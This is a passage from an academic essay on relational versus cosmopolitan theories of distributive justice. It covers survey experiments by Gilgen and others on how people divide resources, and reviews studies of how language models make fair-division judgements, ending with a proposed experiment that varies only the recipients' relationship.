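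The provider's users are not a nation, and they hardly form an instrumental association, since each deals with the provider and not with the other users. Miller's human-rights floor gives the provider a reason to serve the 200 urgent units, though he thinks how much it must do depends on its relationship with the patients. After that, the firms can claim what they paid for, and people whose data improved the system may deserve a reward. The home country could put its own hospitals' routine work next. If its taxpayers had built the data centres as a national project, its citizens might claim equal shares of the capacity.

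The strongest objection is that people don't choose their nationality. Pogge calls it "just one further deep contingency", like race, gender and social class. If a patient gets her test results late because she was born in a poorer country, her own choices don't explain the delay. Her government's policies may partly explain it, but she may have had no say in them.

Miller can answer that people often have claims they did nothing to earn, such as a child's claim to her parents' special care. But parents may favour their child only with what is theirs to give. Nagel describes a form of cosmopolitanism that allows citizens special duties to one another, as long as the global system prevents those duties from causing large-scale injustice. On that view, the home country may put its own hospitals first only if it already had a fair claim to the computing capacity, and Miller's appeal to shared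 nationality does not establish that claim.

### Claims that need no relationship

Simon Caney defends what he calls juridical cosmopolitanism, the claim that there are global principles of distributive justice that include all persons in their scope. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines two economic systems, one prosperous and one extremely poor, that know about each other but have no contact. Two people, one in each system, have the same abilities and needs and work equally hard, but the one in the prosperous system receives much more. Caney sees no fair basis for the difference, so he concludes that claims of justice don't depend on shared institutions. Theorists who think these claims do depend on shared institutions would have to say that, if Atlantis resurfaced, distributive justice would not require us to give its people anything.

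If Caney is right, sharing an AI system matters much less. A student in a poorer country has the same basic claim whether or not she has an account with the provider. Once the urgent work is done, the capacity should go wherever it does most to equalise people's opportunities, which Caney thinks is a better aim than equalising their resources. This would probably favour hospitals and students in poorer countries over firms. But the demand figures don't settle the division, because they don't measure how much each use adds to anyone's opportunities. The provider may also need the firms' fees. If the firms left and the provider had to shut half its servers, the students could end up with less.

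Critics object that equality seems to matter only within certain relationships, where it protects people from being dominated or marginalised. Caney's example doesn't settle this, because people in the poorer system are desperately poor, and a humanitarian duty would be enough to explain why they should be helped. If people in both systems lived comfortably and one system was merely twice as rich, the injustice would be much less obvious.

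In *Critical Remarks on Simon Caney's Humanity-Centered Approach to Global Justice*, Culp (2016) argues that two parts of Caney's method are incompatible. Caney justifies his principles independently of the social practices they will govern, but he also endorses reflective equilibrium, which Culp says does not allow a clear separation between justifying a principle and applying it. Caney could perhaps keep his conclusion without this separation if he examined many practices and found that nationality never affected people's basic claims.

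### Which facts about the provider count

The table applies the four views to facts about the provider that might give people a claim on its capacity.

| View | Ownership | Terms of use | Dependence on the service | Use of people's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel | Counts if a state runs the service in its citizens' name | A contract, which creates no claim to equality | Creates a humanitarian duty if need is extreme | Creates no claim to equality outside a shared state |
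| Sangiovanni | Counts if citizens sustain the service as a public good | Evidence of what the service is for | Counts if the service has become a basic collective good | A contribution that calls for a return |
| Miller | Counts if the service is a national project | Determine what customers can expect | Counts if basic rights are at stake | A contribution that may deserve a reward |
| Caney | Affects who can act, but not who has a claim | Matter only as a means to a just result | Evidence of how much a person would lose | Does not affect basic claims |

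Whether sharing an AI system creates a relationship of justice can change as people come to depend on the system. According to Darrel Moellendorf, members of an association have duties of justice to one another if the association is relatively strong, is largely non-voluntary, supplies a significant part of the background rules of their public lives, and has norms that people can control. An assistant that people use for recipes does not meet these conditions, because they can easily stop using it and it sets no rules for public life. A system that hospitals, courts and benefit offices in several countries could not function without might meet all four. Even then, its users might not owe one another equal shares. Moellendorf thinks that membership of a state calls for equal citizenship, while membership of the global economy calls only for reciprocity.

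If duties of justice come from relationships, a provider can avoid the duties by not entering the relationships. Nagel accepts this for states. He thinks they need not enter the kind of political relationship that creates duties of justice, just as nobody has to marry or have children. A provider could likewise close free access in poorer countries before people there came to depend on it. On a relational view, it might then owe them less, even though they would be worse off. On Caney's view, they would keep their claims, but billions of people who have never used the service would have claims too. No single company could meet them all, so most of the responsibility would fall to governments and international institutions.

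## Whether people change principle with the relationship

In his reply to Baderin and colleagues, Miller describes ordinary people as "practising contextualists", meaning that they use different principles in different relationships, even if they have no theory about it. If he is right, most people would give Cleo 500 of the 900 units if she, Ana and Ben are siblings, but only 150 if they are business partners. Psychologists and sociologists have tested similar claims since the 1970s. Their results suggest that people divide things differently in different settings, but often not in the way Miller's pairings of relationships and principles predict.

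### Theories of how relationships affect fairness

In the early 1970s, many social psychologists thought equity was the universal principle of justice. By equity they meant rewarding people in proportion to what they put in, which is close to desert. Gilgen (2022) explains in *Disentangling Justice* that this view lasted partly because most of the experiments were about work.

In 1975, the social psychologist Morton Deutsch proposed that the principle a group uses depends on its aim. Groups that aim to produce as much as possible will use equity, those that want their members to get on well will use equality, and those that aim at their members' welfare will use need. In his view, each principle helps the group achieve its aim. Equal shares, for example, spare friends from comparing themselves with one another.

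Deutsch's claim differs slightly from Miller's, although their three principles are nearly the same. Deutsch thought a productive group should give most to the people who will use the resources best, whether or not they have earned a reward. If Ana produced most last year but Ben would make better use of the money this year, Ben should get more under Deutsch's rule, even though Ana deserves more. One aim, keeping groups working well, also explains all three of Deutsch's rules, so a universalist could accept them too.

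The anthropologist Alan Fiske later described four basic ways people relate to one another. In communal sharing, they treat each other's needs as their own. In equality matching, they keep things balanced, for example by taking turns or returning favours. In market pricing, they compare everything on one scale, such as money. In authority ranking, people of higher rank get more and get it sooner. Fiske thought people rarely use any of these in a pure form.

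| Deutsch's aim | Fiske's model | Principle | Nearest relationship in Miller's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic output | Market pricing | Equity, or desert | Instrumental association |
| Enjoyable relations | Equality matching | Equality | None (he pairs equality with citizenship) |
| Members' welfare | Communal sharing | Need | Solidaristic community |
| None | Authority ranking | More for higher ranks | None |

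The theories differ most on equality. Deutsch and Fiske expect it among friends and colleagues, while Miller expects it among citizens. The word "solidarity" can also confuse readers, because Deutsch says that groups with a "solidarity" orientation share equally, whereas Miller says that solidaristic communities share by need.

The psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills drew a related distinction in 1979. In a communal relationship, such as friendship, people give each other benefits because the other person needs them. In an exchange relationship, they give one benefit in return for another. Two later experiments used this distinction to study unfair pay. When the other person was a friend rather than a stranger, people who got too little were more satisfied and people who got too much were less satisfied. People evidently care how their friends do, but these experiments measured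 satisfaction, not beliefs about the right principle. An experiment by Lamm and Schwinger, which Gilgen cites, comes closer to measuring those beliefs. Participants were more likely to divide by need when the experimenters described a hypothetical recipient as a close friend.

Gilgen also uses these theories to explain why some people become less willing to give blood or accept nuclear waste near their homes once somebody offers to pay them. The offer leads them to see the request as a sale instead of a favour, and the price then looks too low.

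### The same people in four settings

Gilgen tested the theories directly with what she calls a distributional survey experiment. In 2018, 1,789 people in Switzerland, about 40 per cent of those she contacted, divided money in four imaginary settings. They shared part of a lottery win among three friends, a bonus among three employees, an inheritance among their three grown-up children, and scholarship money among three applicants. Gilgen randomly set the sum at 3,000, 9,000, 18,000 or 30,000 Swiss francs.

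Respondents read a short description of each recipient, which varied at random. Some facts indicated need, such as poor health or tight finances. Others, such as an employee's performance or a friend's reliability, indicated desert, which Gilgen calls merit. Because the sum was fixed, respondents could give more to one person only by giving less to another.

The table's middle columns show how many percentage points a recipient's share of the total rose when the description contained every sign of high need, or every sign of high desert, instead of none. The figures come from adding or subtracting Gilgen's estimates, so they are approximate.

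| Setting | Principle the theories predicted | Gain from high need | Gain from high desert | Respondents who split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | Equality | 30 | 22 | 20 to 29% |
| Work | Desert | 8 to 9 | 36 to 37 | 20 to 29% |
| Family | Need | 6 | 6 | 68% of men, 74% of women |
| Scholarships | Need and desert | 24 to 25 | 8 to 9 | 20 to 29% |

The results for the work setting fit these theories and also Miller's. An employee with high desert and low need received 48 per cent of the bonus on average, while one with high need and low desert received 20 per cent. For scholarships, applicants with high need and low desert received more (41 per cent) than those with high desert and low need (25 per cent).

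The results in the other two settings did not match the theorists' predictions. Most respondents divided the lottery money unequally among their friends, giving more to those who were poor or ill and to those who had proved reliable, whereas Deutsch and Fiske would predict equal shares. Within the family, all three theorists expect people to divide by need, but equal division was by far the most common choice. Gilgen reports in one passage that roughly 60 per cent of splits were equal, a clear majority, though the figures in the table are higher.

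Gilgen described need among friends and among children with the same four facts, so the children's needs were no milder than the friends'. Poor health raised a friend's share by 8 percentage points but a child's by only 2. A tight financial situation raised a friend's share by 11 points but a child's by only 1. People therefore gave need less weight among children than among friends, the opposite of what we would expect if need mattered most within families.

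Gilgen adds that respondents who departed from equality in the family gave more weight to desert than to need. That is true of single facts, since having been very attentive and helpful added 6 points, more than any one sign of need. But a child with two children of her own, poor health and little money also gained about 6 points in total. The averages are small because most respondents ignored all these facts. If 70 per cent did so, an average gain of 6 points means about 20 points among the other 30 per cent.

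Many individuals also changed how they divided things. If at least 60 per cent split the inheritance equally and at most 29 per cent split the bonus equally, then at least 31 per cent split the inheritance equally but not the bonus. This is good evidence against the idea that each person applies one simple rule, such as equal shares, everywhere.

These results are weaker evidence that the relationship caused the change, because the settings also differed in other ways. The money came from a lottery, an employer, an estate or a public fund, and respondents acted as a friend, a boss, a parent or an official. Inheritance may be a special case, because parents may worry that unequal shares will look like unequal love. The same parents might well divide money by need if one child fell ill during the parents' lifetime. The three friends may also not have known one another, so that setting tests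 the respondent's relationship with each friend more than the friends' relationships with one another, which Miller emphasises. Respondents always saw the four settings in the same order, so their earlier answers could have affected later ones.

### One principle or several at once

Gilgen's respondents, taken as a group, seem to have used several principles at once, whereas Miller pairs each relationship with one. Even at work, where desert counted about four times as much as need, a needy employee got 8 or 9 points more than an equally deserving one who was not needy.

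The economist James Konow, whose work Gilgen draws on, proposed an account that fits this pattern better. He thinks people everywhere care about a few general principles, including need, proportional reward and efficiency (producing the largest total benefit), and that context determines how much weight each one gets. On this account, people who give Cleo 500 units as a sibling and 150 as a partner are applying the same principles with different weights.

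Averages cannot show whether individuals weigh principles in this way. If four fifths of respondents divided a bonus purely by desert and one fifth purely by need, the average would look like a compromise even though no respondent had made one. Researchers would have to check whether the same respondent gave more to a needy employee and also more to a hard-working one.

Vignette studies on need, in which people judge short made-up cases, also suggest compromise. In *Hot Off The Press*, Bauer (2025) summarises a series he and his colleagues carried out. When people with no stake in the outcome divided a good, they considered both how much each recipient needed and how much each had produced. If someone produced too little to cover her needs, they made up part of the shortfall by giving less to those who were better off. They made up less of it if she was responsible for producing less or for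 needing more. Under that pattern, Cleo would get more than the 150 units she contributed but less than the 500 she needs, and she would get less still if the need were her own fault.

The same series found that people give most weight to what someone needs to survive, then to what she needs for a decent life, then to belonging, and finally to autonomy. Neither finding depends on how the recipients were related. The priority of survival would fit a floor that applies in every relationship, but only studies that also varied the relationship could confirm this.

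Tests of another relationship-based theory have given weak results. The psychologist Melvin Lerner expected three kinds of relationship to have their own rules of justice: those in which people identify with each other, those in which they see themselves as a unit, such as a team, and those in which they see themselves as separate or opposed. Huxtable's *A social sense of justice* reports three studies from the University of Victoria in which participants judged what was fair in conflicts between people related in these ways.

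In the first two studies, participants' views about distribution supported Lerner's theory only partly and inconsistently. They preferred to settle disputes through joint problem-solving, which is cooperative, but favoured a competitive rule for the outcome. This rule, which Lerner called justified self-interest, lets each side pursue what it wants as long as nobody cheats. The third study tested a revised version of the theory. Only two of its six rules matched a relationship that was supposed to make them fair. Huxtable concludes that relationships influence judgements of fairness, but that the theories predict those judgements poorly.

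These results count against Lerner's list more than against contextualism in general. Huxtable's participants were also judging conflicts, which may have made a competitive rule seem more natural than it would for siblings dividing money amicably. Still, a contextualist who relies on everyday judgements needs them to follow a predictable pattern. Among Gilgen's settings, judgements followed such a pattern most clearly at work.

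### Comparing relationships across countries

Researchers have to vary both the relationship and the community in the same study to separate their effects. Studies that vary only the community find large differences. Gilgen describes research by Henrich and colleagues, who ran economic games in 15 small-scale societies. One was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Play differed widely between societies. People were more generous and cooperative where daily life involved more market trade and where they gained more from working together, as the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia do.

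Gilgen also cites an online experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, who found that Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians. This gap was larger than the one between conservatives and others within either country. The researchers attributed the difference between the countries to views of fairness, not views about whether equality makes an economy less productive.

Neither study shows whether people in these places would also treat siblings and colleagues differently. Gilgen's own research provides some evidence on this, because she presented her four settings to 1,081 students at the University of Bern and 358 graduate students at Princeton University. The table shows how many divided the money equally.

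| Setting | Bern | Princeton |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 27% | 14% |
| Work | 29% | 17% |
| Family | 62% of men, 73% of women | 46% of men, 59% of women |
| Scholarships | 17% of men, 19% of women | 10% of men, 9% of women |

The frequency of equal splits depended on both the setting and the university, but more on the setting. At both universities, equal splits were most common in the family and least common for scholarships. They were 31 to 43 percentage points more common in the family than at work, depending on the university and the students' gender. Within the same setting, they were 7 to 16 points more common at Bern than at Princeton.

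In the scholarship setting, however, the two groups ranked the other principles differently. Bern students gave 44 per cent of the money to an applicant with high need and low desert, and 18 per cent to one with low need and high desert. Princeton students gave these applicants 28 and 41 per cent. Both groups were answering the same question about the same kinds of applicant, so this looks like the variation between communities that Miller mostly rejects.

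He could reply that culture affects how people interpret a context, and that students in the two places see a scholarship differently. If students in Bern think of it as help for people who could not otherwise study, and students in Princeton think of it as a prize for the best, they may still agree that help should go to those who need it and prizes to those who deserve them. Gilgen gives this reading some support by suggesting that students' answers may reflect the scholarship policies at their own universities. But those policies could equally have shaped what the students think is just. Researchers could test this simply by asking both groups about money labelled "help with living costs" and money labelled "a prize for achievement".

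The samples are also a poor guide to Switzerland and the United States as a whole. Only 8.5 per cent of the students Gilgen contacted in Bern took part, and about 12 per cent of those at Princeton. Only the Bern sample included undergraduates. The study is also a much narrower test than Henrich's, which covered 15 societies, because it compares two wealthy universities in countries that both value reward for achievement.

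### Disagreement about contexts or about principles

Survey respondents who disagree may differ about the context, as Miller thinks, or about the principles themselves, as Ulas suspects, writing in Baderin and colleagues. The same two explanations are possible when people disagree about the employee who could get a relative a job.

Miller had much of his theory before he turned to the survey evidence, and Ulas also worries that someone who has invested years in a theory may read mixed results as support when they merely fail to refute it. Miller accepts that he started with a rough theory and says a researcher needs one to know which answers matter. He compares it to a scientific hypothesis, which evidence can overturn.

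Gilgen's family setting provides some evidence for Ulas's explanation. Respondents knew they were dividing money among their own children, so there was little doubt about the relationship. Most chose equality, but many others gave weight to help or need. Some of this variation comes from the descriptions, which differed between respondents, but confusion about the context is unlikely to explain it.

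Miller could instead treat the equal shares as a default. He already does this for experiments in which participants reward others for their performance and lean towards equality, although his theory predicts that they will follow desert. He suggests that equal shares are simple, help when nobody is sure who deserves what, and protect the person dividing from accusations of bias. Gilgen's respondents knew the relevant facts, so uncertainty probably does not explain their choice, and the fear of seeming to have a favourite child is a more plausible reason. But if Miller can call equal shares a default wherever his theory predicts something else, equal shares can never count against the theory. He needs to say in advance when he expects people to depart from the default.

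The family result also illustrates a dilemma that Ulas raises for Miller. If most people believe that parents should leave equal shares, even when one child is in need, Miller has to decide whether his pairing is wrong or most people are. He allows that a whole society can be wrong about justice, but he also doubts that philosophers can know better than everyone else what it requires. Ulas suggests that a contextualist could correct people about one context by appealing to others that they get right. Miller might, for example, ask parents why they would help a friend in need but not their own child.

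### Principles that people find afterwards

Baderin doubts that principles produce people's verdicts. Miller assumes that people reason like judges, who combine facts and principles to reach a decision. Baderin cites evidence that people often reason like barristers, who start with the conclusion and look for arguments.

One of her examples is a British study of inheritance tax. Participants opposed the tax because it takes money from people who have worked hard for it. When the researchers pointed out that the heirs had not worked for the money, participants kept their view and said that the family as a whole deserved it. People can even misremember facts to fit their moral judgments. In another study, participants read about a man who left a restaurant without paying, either because he had heard that his daughter was in an accident or because he wanted to get away with it. A week later,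 those who read the second version remembered the bill as larger.

Gilgen's design avoids part of this problem, because she inferred people's principles from how they divided the money rather than asking for their reasons. But it also picked up influences few people would defend as principles. Friends with Arabic names got significantly smaller shares than friends with Swiss names, although their descriptions were otherwise equivalent on average. A pattern in people's decisions may therefore reflect prejudice or habit as well as their views of justice.

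Miller replies that he wants a "rational reconstruction" of people's beliefs, meaning what they would believe if they made their views consistent, rather than an exact record of what they believe now. He compares this with framing effects, where describing the same outcome as lives lost instead of lives saved changes people's choices. Most people can see on reflection that something has gone wrong. Miller claims only that people would have reason to accept the reconstructed theory, not that they would all accept it. He would also discount answers biased by social position. Gilgen found a hint of such bias, since respondents in the highest occupational class gave more weight to desert at work than those in the lowest classes, though the difference wasn't clear in the other settings.

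This reply works well when people make an error that they would recognise. It works less well for inheritance tax. Someone who opposes the tax but believes that people should have only what they have earned could become consistent either by accepting the tax, because heirs have not earned the money, or by giving up that belief. Consistency alone does not determine which she should do. Baderin argues that when Miller keeps the principle and corrects the verdict, he relies on his own judgement rather than public opinion.

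Miller also argues that people can share a concept of justice only if they broadly agree about how to use it. That seems right, but the agreement could be quite limited. People can agree that it is unjust to cheat a partner or let a child starve, and still disagree about whether parents should leave more to the child who needs it.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

An experiment could separate disagreement about the context from disagreement about principles by varying only the relationship between the people involved. Participants would say what they think is a fair way to divide 900 units that Ana, Ben and Cleo earned by repairing and selling furniture. The three people's contributions and needs would be the same as before in every version.

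In one version the three are siblings with no business agreement, and in another they are unrelated business partners. In a third version they are siblings with a partnership agreement, and participants learn nothing else about them. In the last version, participants also read one of two descriptions of the siblings, assigned at random. Half read that the siblings live together, support one another through illness and signed the agreement only for tax reasons. The other half read that the siblings had barely spoken for years and went into business because each had useful skills.

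| Version | If people disagree about the context | If people disagree about principles |
|---|---|---|
| Siblings only | Nearly everyone gives Cleo about 500 | Answers already differ |
| Partners only | Nearly everyone gives Cleo about 150 | Answers may already differ |
| Siblings with an agreement | Answers differ | Answers differ |
| Same, with added details | Answers differ less within each half | Answers still differ within each half |

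If participants agreed about the two simple versions, that would support Miller's explanation. The added details would then show why participants differed about the siblings with an agreement. If the details made their answers more alike, they had been unsure how to describe the relationship. If not, they probably disagreed about whether family or business comes first.

To test Baderin's objection, the researchers could remove the reason a participant gives. If a participant gives Cleo 500 units because she needs medical treatment, they could say that an insurer will pay for it and ask the participant to divide the money again. If the participant still gives Cleo 500 and looks for a new reason, need probably didn't determine the original amount. To test Miller's idea of default equality, the researchers could tell half the participants that Ana, Ben and Cleo accept the facts about their needs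 and will never find out who divided the money. If people choose equal shares mainly out of caution, this half should choose them less often.

Running the experiment in several countries would help separate the effects of relationship and community, provided the researchers described how close the siblings are rather than relying on the word "siblings" alone. If participants everywhere favoured distribution by need among close siblings and by desert among partners, that would support Miller's claim that the pairings hold across cultures. The researchers could also ask participants what an AI assistant should recommend to the same three people, since participants may apply different norms to a machine than to a relative or a colleague.

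## How language models divide things between people

Researchers usually test how a language model divides things by giving it a list of goods and a number for how much each recipient values each good. The model then proposes a division, picks one from a menu, or judges one the researchers made. The researchers check which formal criteria of fairness its answers meet and compare those answers with people's answers to the same task. People change how they divide things from one setting to another, as Gilgen found in Switzerland. Most of these tests can't show whether models do too, because they specify the recipients' valuations but no relationship between the recipients.

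### Three criteria of fair division

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, give an example with two people and three goods. Call the people Ana and Ben, and the goods a bicycle, a guitar and a lamp. Ana values them at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. A division may leave some goods unassigned.

A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's goods than their own. It is equitable if the value each person places on their own goods is the same, or as close to equal as possible. It satisfies maximin if the lowest value anyone receives is as high as possible.

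| Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Guitar | 45 | 40 | Envy-freeness |
| Lamp | Bicycle | 35 | 35 | Equitability |
| Bicycle | Guitar and lamp | 45 | 65 | Maximin |
| Bicycle and lamp | Guitar | 80 | 40 | Largest total value |

The equitable division leaves Ana envious, because she values Ben's bicycle at 45 and her own lamp at only 35. Both would also be better off with the first division. Under maximin, Ana envies Ben again, since his guitar and lamp are worth 55 to her. No division that hands out all three goods is envy-free here, because each person would need at least half of their own total of 100, and no such division gives both that much.

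None of the criteria refers to need or desert, and none depends on who the recipients are, so a division that meets one of them when Ana and Ben are siblings also meets it when they are business partners. A model that always met one of the criteria would therefore be applying a single standard, but a test using only these criteria could not detect a switch from dividing by need to dividing by desert.

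### Models as planners

Hosseini and Khanna gave four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to people in 2007. They asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. The models' answers favoured equitability much less than people's did. In one problem, only one division gave everyone exactly equal value. About 33 per cent of people proposed it, but GPT-4o did so once in 100 attempts and the other three models never did.

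Another problem had three people, three goods and 5 units of money. The first person valued the goods at 45, 30 and 25, the second at 35, 40 and 25, and the third at 50, 5 and 45. If the first person gets the first good, the second person the second and the third person the third, they receive values of 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person then brings all three to 45. This division made up 55 per cent of the human respondents' answers, 8 per cent of GPT-4o's, 2 per cent of Gemini's and none of the other two models'. The third person still envies the first, whose good she values at 50, so the human respondents who chose this division put equal value ahead of avoiding envy.

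Some models' answers changed when they could choose from a menu of divisions. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70 per cent of the time in four of them. Llama and Gemini still almost never picked it. Hosseini and Khanna note that when models had to construct a division themselves, they often went through the goods one at a time, giving each to whoever valued it most. This can produce a high total value or an envy-free division, but it rarely gives people equal value. GPT-4o's low score therefore partly reflects difficulty finding equal divisions, and does not show that it would reject one.

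The models' divisions also changed when the prompt made the model one of the recipients, sometimes in its own favour and sometimes against it. People's answers did not change significantly. The researchers did not vary the relationship between recipients in any of these problems.

### Models as recipients

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave the model a share and asked whether it was acceptable. They told the model it was one of four pirates who had found ten items of treasure, and told it how much it valued each item. In one example, the whole treasure was worth $236 to the model, and its share, a trophy and a jacket, was worth $73. In some versions, they also listed the other pirates' items, or asked the model whether it wanted to keep its share or swap with another pirate.

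The researchers paired each model's answers with those of 150 people, mostly from the United States and Canada, who had each answered ten such questions. The main results cover seven models: Phi-4-14B, Gemma-3-27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, DeepSeek-R1, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent of them.

The study also used several criteria weaker than envy-freeness. A division is proportional if each of the four recipients gets at least a quarter of the total value by their own valuation. In the example, a quarter is $59, so a share worth $73 is enough. A recipient's maximin share is what she could be sure of getting if she sorted the items into four piles and the others chose first. This differs from the earlier example, where maximin means choosing the best outcome for the worst-off person. Two other criteria allow a shortfall that a single item would remove.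 The table shows how often people and two of the models accepted a share, counting a refusal to swap as acceptance.

| Criterion the division met | People | DeepSeek-70B | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | 81% | 82% | 100% |
| Proportional | 66% | 58% | 47% |
| Maximin share | 46% | 42% | 1% |
| Proportional up to one item | 48% | 42% | 1% |
| Envy-free up to one item | 39% | 34% | 4% |

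People and models ranked the criteria in much the same way, but most models accepted far fewer of the weaker divisions. Depending on the model, its answers matched those of the person it was paired with 55 to 67 per cent of the time. Phi-4, a small model, had the highest rate at 67 per cent, while GPT-5.6-Terra reached 61 per cent. Models agreed most with people when the share was very small or very large, which was also when people agreed most with one another.

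Models differed from people in their swaps too. Models took at least 80 per cent of the swaps that would benefit both sides, while people took less than half. People took 17 per cent of the swaps that would help the other pirate but leave themselves worse off. Six of the models took none of these, and Gemma took 2 per cent. People took 72 per cent of the swaps that benefited only themselves. Four models took nearly all of these, but DeepSeek-R1 took only 35 per cent.

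A strict standard of fairness can hurt the person an AI system acts for, because whole items often can't be divided exactly fairly. If Ana's software agent rejects every share that leaves her slightly envious, it may turn down a deal she would have accepted. Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the criterion the models applied depended mostly on the question. The models often checked for proportionality or envy when asked whether a share was acceptable, but mostly considered their own gain when asked about swapping. A designer can therefore change an agent's standard of fairness unintentionally by changing what it has to decide.

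Like the older models, these newer ones favour envy-free divisions. Han and colleagues did not test equitability, so their results don't show whether newer models still favour equitable divisions less than people do.

### Replacing pirates with siblings

Han and colleagues varied the relationship to some extent. In tests of five of the models, they replaced the pirates with siblings, competitors, refugees, burglars or simply "persons", and sometimes changed what the group was dividing. They concluded that the overall pattern of answers stayed the same.

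The clearest comparison is between pirates and siblings who have found the same kind of treasure. Of the 50 such comparisons the study allows, across five models and the different criteria, only six show a significant difference. Five of those come from Gemma, which accepted 75 per cent of envy-free shares as a pirate and 54 per cent as a sibling. But its acceptance also fell, to 49 per cent, when the pirates became burglars, so it was probably reacting to the change of wording rather than to kinship.

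One result looks more like a response to the relationship. When the group had won the items in a competition, DeepSeek-70B accepted a share worth at least half the total value 75 per cent of the time among competitors, but only 40 per cent of the time among siblings. Perhaps it treated taking so much as less fair within a family. But when the items were treasure instead of winnings, the figure for siblings was also 75 per cent, so the effect is not reliable.

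These comparisons provide little evidence about Miller's pairings. The prompts did not mention anyone's needs or contributions, so a model that would divide things between siblings by need had no information about their needs. There were also no human answers for the sibling version, and the model was judging its own share, not dividing things among others.

### Responsibility for one's own need

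In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested whether models hold people responsible for their own needs. They described two patients who both needed a kidney when only one was available. Patient B had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs, and Patient A had not. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, and compared them with people surveyed by Chan and colleagues in 2024.

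Models and people both rated Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour at about 4.4 on a five-point scale, but they disagreed about who should get the kidney. Among people, 68 per cent gave it to Patient A, 3 per cent gave it to Patient B and the rest chose to decide at random. Reasoning models chose Patient A only 9 per cent of the time and other models 25 per cent, and most of the remaining answers were to decide at random. Models also considered it more unfair to decide on the basis of Patient B's behaviour, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people.

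In most of the written reasoning that the researchers examined, models that had rated Patient B highly responsible acknowledged this but set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose Patient A.

The two patients had equal medical need, so the question was whether desert should decide between them. Miller argues that equality is the right principle between citizens, and because a kidney can't be divided, the closest equivalent is to choose at random. If we think of the patients as fellow citizens, most models came closer to his principle than most people did. But a model that favoured equality in every relationship would have given the same answer. The researchers didn't test cases where the patients were siblings or colleagues, so the result doesn't show whether models change their principle with the relationship.

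Models do take responsibility into account in some divisions. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people who needed help with medical bills, rent or education. The models gave more to people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as being laid off after poor sales, than to people who had lost a job through drinking. Surveys in Western countries have found a similar pattern. Models may have penalised responsibility here but not with kidneys because money can be divided, so favouring one person need not leave the other with nothing. The applicants were again strangers to one another.

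### Relationships and languages in other tests

Two studies varied how close people were in moral dilemmas that did not involve dividing anything. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that people's judgements shifted a great deal when, for example, someone broke a law for a parent rather than a stranger. Many models' judgements shifted less, or inconsistently. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked models whether to report someone, varying how close that person was and how serious the matter was. The models' own decisions resembled what they judged morally right more than what they predicted people would do. When predicting people's behaviour, they cited loyalty much more often if the person was close.

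A model may thus be able to predict that people favour those close to them without doing so itself. This gives some reason to expect models to vary their divisions less than people do. But these dilemmas involve a tie between the person deciding and one other person, whereas Miller is concerned with how the recipients are related to each other.

Dictator games, in which one player decides how to split money with another, have a similar limitation. A model that already gives a stranger almost half can't treat a sibling much better without giving away more than it keeps. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model gave 46 per cent to an unspecified "other player". People gave away about 28 per cent on average, according to a review cited in *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025).

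*The Language of Bargaining* (2026) tested ultimatum games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. In one version of the prompt, results for the player receiving the offer were significantly different in Gujarati than in English or Hindi, while the differences for the player making the offer were not significant. If language affects a division when the relationship stays the same, an assistant may vary its advice by community even though nobody decided that it should.

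### A test that changes only the relationship

None of these studies varied the relationship between recipients while keeping their needs, contributions and valuations the same. A study could do this by asking a model to divide 900 units among Ana, Ben and Cleo, changing only whether they are siblings, business partners or residents of one town who share a public surplus.

The figures used so far would not suit this test well, because an even mixture of need and desert gives nearly equal shares. A better test would make Ben the neediest and give Cleo both the smallest need and the smallest contribution.

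| Principle | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 250 | 500 | 150 |
| Desert | 450 | 300 | 150 |
| Equality | 300 | 300 | 300 |

With these figures, Cleo gets more than 150 units only if equality carries some weight. If a model mixes the three principles and hands out all 900 units, its weights can be worked out from two of the shares:

weight of equality = (Cleo's share − 150) / 150

weight of need = (Ben's share − 300) / 200

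The weight of desert is 1 minus the weights of need and equality. For example, a division of 340, 380 and 180 gives need a weight of 0.4, equality 0.2 and desert 0.4. On Miller's scheme, need should have a weight of about 1 among siblings, and desert should have a weight of about 1 among partners. A model that applied one principle, or one fixed mixture, would keep the same weights whatever the relationship. Researchers should calculate the weights for each answer separately, because a model that switches between principles could have the same average weights as one that mixes them.

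*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) makes a similar comparison for political loyalty. It measures the difference between what simulated people give to supporters of their own party and what they give to supporters of the rival party.

The earlier studies suggest some precautions. When Lukk showed models appeals that differed only in the applicants' names, the models nearly always split the money equally. Differences by race were about $36 in prompts like these, but $121 when the appeals also differed in other ways. A model that sees the sibling and partner versions side by side may likewise recognise a test, so each version should appear separately, among unrelated problems. Researchers should also include a change of wording that ought not to matter, like Han and colleagues' burglars, to measure how much the answers change anyway.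 They should ask models both to construct a division and to choose one from a menu, because GPT-4o's answers to the two tasks were so different.

Repeating the test in several languages would help show whether the answers also vary by community. Another version could omit the relationship, to test whether the model's output includes a question about it before dividing anything.

### What a match with people would prove

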